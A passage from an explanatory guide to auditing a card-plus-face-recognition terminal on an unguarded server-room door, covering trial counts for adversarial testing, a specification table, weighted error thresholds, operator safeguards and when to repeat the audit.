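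If each independent trial needs a new attacker and a new victim, 86 trials take 172 people. The laboratory can use fewer people by testing whole episodes of three attempts each. It needs 29 episodes without a success to claim a success rate below 10% per episode, which takes 58 people and 87 attempts. This design also doesn't assume that the three attempts in an episode are independent, so testers can change the angle or the lighting after a refusal, as a real attacker would.

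The laboratory needs 86 trials for each attack under each set of conditions. For example, testing five attacks in the darkest and brightest permitted light, each at the shortest and longest permitted distance, would make 20 combinations and 1,720 trials. A product that is too weak in one combination still has to pass the 86 trials of that combination, so testing many combinations doesn't make it easier for a bad product to pass.

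Allowing no successful attacks makes it harder for a good product to pass. If an attack succeeds on 1% of attempts, the product is well within the 3.45% limit but has only a 42% chance of getting through 86 trials without a successful attack. Even if the success rate were 0.1% in each of the 20 combinations, the product would pass all of them only 18% of the time. The FIDO Alliance similarly notes that vendors have to beat its limits by a wide margin to be confident of passing.

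Allowing one success per combination would raise the number of trials in each to 136, and the chance of passing all 20 to about 84%. But a laboratory that sees one success should investigate it before attributing it to chance, because a small adjustment might make the attack work every time. For evaluations at a high security level, CEN's March 2024 draft also generally allows no successes within the effort limit.

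### A specification for one server-room door

The table gives the requirement for this door. Twenty administrators may open it, nobody guards it, and the likely attacker is the former contractor, who has now copied an administrator's card. The numbers are invented, but an actual audit needs a figure for each.

| Entry | Specification |
|---|---|
| Protected asset | Servers with customer records; a loss of €2 million per break-in |
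| System | One model of terminal, with the versions of its camera, protective glass, cropping software, recognition network and PAD |
| Decision rule | A card plus a one-to-one face match at a threshold of 0.50; no automatic template updates |
| Attacker's goal | To enter as the holder of the copied card |
| Attacker's knowledge | The recognition network and all the defences, which count as public; no passwords or keys |
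| Attacker's access | The camera side of the door at any hour; photographs of the victim from the internet, but no help from the victim |
| Effort ceiling | 29 points on CEN's March 2024 draft scale, the top of Enhanced Basic |
| Allowed changes | Anything the attacker can wear, hold or shine at the camera, however conspicuous |
| Light | 200 to 500 lux at the face, plus whatever light the attacker brings |
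| Image noise | Random error with a standard deviation of up to 4 levels out of 255 |
| Distance and pose | 40 to 80 cm from the camera, with the head turned by up to 15 degrees |
| Time | Up to 10 seconds per attempt |
| Attempt limit | Three failures per card in 30 days; the card then stays blocked until staff have spoken to its holder |
| Tests | A search with full access to the network, then physical trials of the best attacks on the installed version, with controls |
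| Sample size | 86 independent trials, or 29 episodes of three attempts, for each attack and set of conditions |
| Pass mark | No successful attack, and a false reject rate below 5% for genuine users |
| Exclusions | Forced entry, tailgating, injected images, software flaws, dishonest staff, identical twins and backdoors in the training data |

The choice of a card plus a face follows guidance from the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which advises operators of critical sites. Its *Biometric Authentication in Automatic Access Control Systems* recommends combining a token with a one-to-one comparison wherever nobody supervises the door. The 2018 CEN specification also assumes a card and lists data centres among its intended areas of use.

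The audit assumes that the attacker knows the defences, because secrecy is unreliable. Berghoff and colleagues recommend treating defences like ciphers, which should stay secure even when the attacker knows how they work. An owner who set a lower requirement because the vendor kept its defences secret would have to repeat the audit if the details leaked.

The effort ceiling is tied to a specific edition because the weights change between editions. A formal evaluation would use the ISO/IEC 19989-1 weights for attacks at the camera, so it might need a different ceiling.

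The attempt limit is stricter than most, and a successful entry doesn't reset the count. The contractor could still try twice a month without reaching the limit, so the system should also message the cardholder after every failure. NPSA warn that very low limits lock out genuine users, and give 1% to 5% as the usual range for false non-matches. If each administrator uses the door ten times a month and it wrongly refuses 5% of attempts, about three of the 20 cards would be blocked in a year, assuming failures are independent. That is tolerable for a server room, but the same rule would cause constant trouble at the main entrance.

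The 5% limit on refusals also needs a definition. Under CEN's 2018 definitions, false alarms from the liveness check count as false rejections, and a "generalized" rate also counts people the system could not enrol, as if all their attempts had failed. If 2% of staff can't enrol and the door refuses the others 4% of the time, the generalized rate is 5.9%, so the product would pass a 5% limit on the ordinary rate but fail the same limit on the generalized rate.

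Much of this specification has to come from the site. Germany's security office, BSI (2023), treats the conditions of each use as a separate dimension of an AI audit, alongside the system's life cycle and its technical properties. The consultancy usd reports that BSI has also drafted general audit criteria for AI systems, called A5, whose first module is independent of the application. General criteria can require an auditor to state the operating conditions, but someone has to measure the actual values on site, such as the 200 lux in the corridor.

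Vendors should already have some of the other entries in writing. CEN's March 2024 draft requires a public document called the "security target" that describes the product, its typical users, the intended environment, the assets, the threats and the mechanism that addresses each threat. The FIDO Alliance requires vendors to describe what installers may change, and the laboratory must check that a permitted change, such as a protective cover over the camera, does no harm.

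The extremes of light and distance are only a starting point for choosing test conditions, because an attack may work best between them, as Cao and colleagues' coloured lamp did. CEN's draft helps with this choice by having the laboratory first find the limits within which the product still works for genuine users, then use what it learns to plan the attacks.

### Changing one entry at a time

Each row below changes one thing about the server-room door and leaves the rest as it was.

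| Change | Limit per episode | Limit per attempt | Trials without a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3.45% | 86 |
| A guard who stops half of the remaining intruders | 20% | 7.2% | 41 |
| A fixed lamp | 10% | 3.45% | 86, in half as many conditions |
| A one-hour block after three failures, instead of a block until staff act | 10% | 0.29% | 1,024 |
| An iris reader instead of a face reader | 10% | 3.45% | 86, with different attacks |

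The guard halves *b* and so doubles *p*∗. An auditor could instead use CEN's draft scale, which adds 3 points for exploitation if a trained person oversees the door remotely, so attacks that scored 27 to 29 points without a guard would exceed the ceiling. Or the specification could rule out conspicuous objects because the guard would notice them. Each of these methods is reasonable, but using more than one counts the same guard more than once. The original requirement still applies whenever the guard is away.

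The fixed lamp changes none of the limits, and the attacker can still bring her own lamp. But the fixed lamp narrows the range of light from 200–500 lux to, say, 450–550 lux, so the laboratory can test one light level instead of two and run half as many trials.

The length of the lockout has by far the largest effect on the number of trials needed. With a one-hour block and no other limit, an attacker alone in the corridor for twelve hours could make three attempts an hour, or 36 in all. To keep her overall chance of success that night to 10%, each attempt can have at most a 0.29% chance. Keeping the block in place until staff have dealt with it reduces the trials needed for each combination from 1,024 to 86 and costs the owner almost nothing.

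Replacing the face reader with an iris reader does not change *p*∗, because the loss, the frequency of attacks and the other barriers stay the same. It does change which attacks fall within the ceiling. Some drop out because getting a usable picture of the victim's iris can add 4 points or more. The laboratory also has to make prints, lenses and artificial eyes instead of masks and glasses. NPSA rate iris recognition as the most accurate method and consider faces relatively easy to copy, especially at unmonitored doors. They also recommend enrolling both eyes, but if the reader then accepts either eye, an attacker needs to copy only the easier one.

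### Weighing attacks against ordinary impostors

The specification sets the threshold at 0.50, and someone has to justify that number, because a threshold chosen by considering only genuine users and ordinary impostors may be far too low.

The combined rate *FAR*ω, which Tekampe and colleagues proposed for the BEAT project, takes attacks into account by using the weight ω to balance the acceptance rate for fakes (*SFAR*) against the rate for ordinary impostors (*FAR*). A second weight, β, sets *FAR*ω against the false reject rate for genuine users (*FRR*):

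$$WER_{\omega,\beta} = \beta \cdot FAR_\omega + (1-\beta)\cdot FRR$$

ω can represent the share of attacks among illegitimate attempts, or how serious a successful attack is compared with an ordinary false match. A β near 1 means the owner cares much more about wrong acceptances than about wrong refusals. The method sets the threshold where β · *FAR*ω and (1 − β) · *FRR* are closest.

The next table adds invented rates for fakes to the example of three thresholds from the beginning.

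| Threshold | *FAR* | *SFAR* | *FRR* | *FAR*ω, ω = 0 | *FAR*ω, ω = 0.1 | *FAR*ω, ω = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1% | 40% | 0.5% | 1% | 4.9% | 20.5% |
| 0.40 | 0.1% | 15% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 1.59% | 7.55% |
| 0.50 | 0.01% | 1% | 4% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.51% |

With β = 0.5, the method picks the row where *FAR*ω is closest to *FRR*. An owner who ignores attacks (ω = 0) gets a threshold of 0.30, at which fakes succeed 40% of the time. If one illegitimate attempt in ten is an attack, the threshold rises to 0.40, and if half are, it rises to 0.50. Raising β also raises the threshold. With β = 0.9, even an owner who ignores attacks gets 0.40.

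According to Tekampe and colleagues, ω depends on where the system is used. Attacks are unlikely at a supervised airport gate and much more likely on an unsupervised portable device. An unguarded server-room door is closer to the portable device.

The weight given to attacks, ω, can also change which product is best. In a comparison of four face recognition systems on a public set of print and screen attacks, one system had the lowest combined error when attacks were very rare, and another did when they were more common. Adding liveness checks reduced the combined error, averaged over all values of ω, from 11.7–16.2% to 1.8–3.2%. These systems date from 2014 or earlier, so the numbers are obsolete, but a buyer comparing products today still needs to know which value of ω a ranking assumes.

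The weighted rate can't replace *p*∗, because it lets a product offset a high acceptance rate for fakes by refusing fewer staff. In the example, ω = 0.1 leads to a threshold at which an attacker succeeds on 15% of attempts, more than four times the server room's 3.45% limit. Only the 0.50 threshold meets that limit. An owner should therefore first discard every threshold that breaks the limit for the worst attack, then use the weights to choose among the rest.

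Tekampe and colleagues choose the threshold on one set of data and report the error rates on another, because using the same data for both would make the product look better than it is. For the same reason, a vendor who adjusts the threshold after a failed trial needs new trials with new people and new artefacts.

### What the operator has to enforce

The audit result holds only while the door matches its specification, which depends largely on the people who run it. An installer who lowers the threshold to stop complaints could quickly invalidate the result. NPSA treat checking that the settings are still correct as part of routine maintenance.

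The terminal has to refuse pictures outside the ranges for light, noise, distance and pose. If the lamp fails, the door will then refuse everyone and staff will need another way in. An attacker could break the lamp to force the site to use it. NPSA insists that the route for people who can't use the biometric may be slower but must be no less secure, because attackers will otherwise take it. The 3.45% limit is irrelevant if whoever answers the intercom opens the server room for anyone who gives an administrator's name.

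Several of NPSA's other recommendations protect particular entries in the specification:

- A trusted person supervises each enrolment, and a different person administers the system. This makes it harder for one dishonest employee to enrol an outsider.
- The system links each card to the record of its own holder, so that two employees can't swap cards.
- Someone monitors the alarms for suspected fakes and tampering around the clock. Without this, a blocked card tells nobody that an attack is under way.
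- The log records the number of failed attempts and the reason for each.
- Maintenance engineers can't read the stored biometric records or the configuration files.
- The administrators' own login doesn't use the same biometric method as the door. An attacker who can fool the method would otherwise be able to change the settings too.
- The entrance prevents tailgating, which the audit excluded.

Someone needs to take responsibility for each exclusion. The owner might assign tailgating to the company that installs the turnstile and software flaws to a penetration tester. An exclusion that nobody covers may be the attacker's easiest route, and Berghoff and colleagues expect a reasonable attacker to prefer any cheaper method that doesn't involve the AI system.

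### Reporting the risk that remains

A report that gives the attack success rate as 0% invites readers to think that attacks are impossible. The number of trials and the upper limit are more honest. For the server-room door, the summary could read:

> We tested five attacks under four sets of conditions, with 86 trials of each combination, and the terminal refused every attempt. For each combination, we are 95% confident that the attack succeeds on fewer than 3.45% of attempts. Another attack, which at 33 points was above the effort ceiling, opened the door. We did not test injected images, tailgating or collusion by staff.

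The attack at 33 points doesn't fail the product, but the owner can't ignore it. Suppose someone capable of it tries once in 50 years and always gets past the camera. With the same loss and barriers behind the door, the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.5 × €2 million = €20,000 a year, twice what the owner accepted from all the attacks within the ceiling. The owner can add a barrier, accept the risk in writing, or raise the ceiling and look for a better terminal.

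CEN's draft requires the laboratory's full report to give a verdict and reasons for every test, along with any constraints and assumptions that affected the results. The report goes first to the certification body, and the laboratory may have to remove sensitive details before the vendor or sponsor sees it. A site owner who buys a certified product may never receive the report, so the contract should entitle the owner to at least the results for each attack, the effort scores with their subtotals, and the list of what the laboratory left out.

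### When to repeat the audit

A certificate usually expires after a fixed period, but the door can change long before that. Berghoff and colleagues point out that retraining a network in operation raises the question of when and how often to evaluate it again. CEN's March 2024 draft leaves this open. In a note, the editors ask whether to add a clause on updates or to leave them to each certification scheme. Until there is a rule, the specification can include its own:

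| What has changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The recognition network, liveness check or cropping software | The choice of threshold, the search for attacks and all the trials |
| The camera, its protective glass or the lamp | The physical trials, and the tests with genuine users |
| A lower threshold or a higher attempt limit | The calculation of the limits and the physical trials |
| A higher threshold | Only the tests with genuine users |
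| The site, or what the room contains | The calculation of *p*∗ and the measurement of light and other conditions |
| A newly published attack, or a cheaper way to make an old one | The effort score, and trials of that attack if it now falls within the ceiling |

After a software update, the laboratory has to search for new attacks as well as retest the old glasses. The old glasses were optimised against the previous network and may fail on the new one even if it is no more robust. Raising the threshold is the one change that can't help an attacker, provided everything else stays the same, because every picture that passes the new threshold would also have passed the old one.

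Moving the same terminal to another building can invalidate the result. CEN warn in the 2018 specification that an evaluation does not guarantee performance at any other site. A change in the room's contents can also mean that the audit no longer supports the decision to rely on the door, even if the door is unchanged. If the company moves its payment system into the server room and the possible loss rises to €10 million, *p*∗ falls from 10% to 2%. The maximum acceptable success rate per attempt is then 0.67%, and the laboratory would need 445 trials without a success instead of 86.

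Published test criteria also become outdated. In 2022, Britain's test standard for biometric access control was due for new attack definitions and performance levels (Biometric Update, *Ingenium rewrites CPNI test standard for biometric access control*). CEN's 2018 specification for critical infrastructure still refers to the 2017 edition of the standard for testing liveness checks, and came up for review in January 2026.

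Some changes are unplanned, such as a lens getting dirty, a lamp dimming or staff finding a way to wedge the door open. NPSA recommend monitoring how often each terminal refuses genuine users and investigating any clear difference between terminals or over time. A rise in refusals often has a harmless cause, but it can also mean that the camera no longer captures the same kind of image as it did during the audit. A sudden fall deserves the same attention, since somebody may have lowered the threshold.
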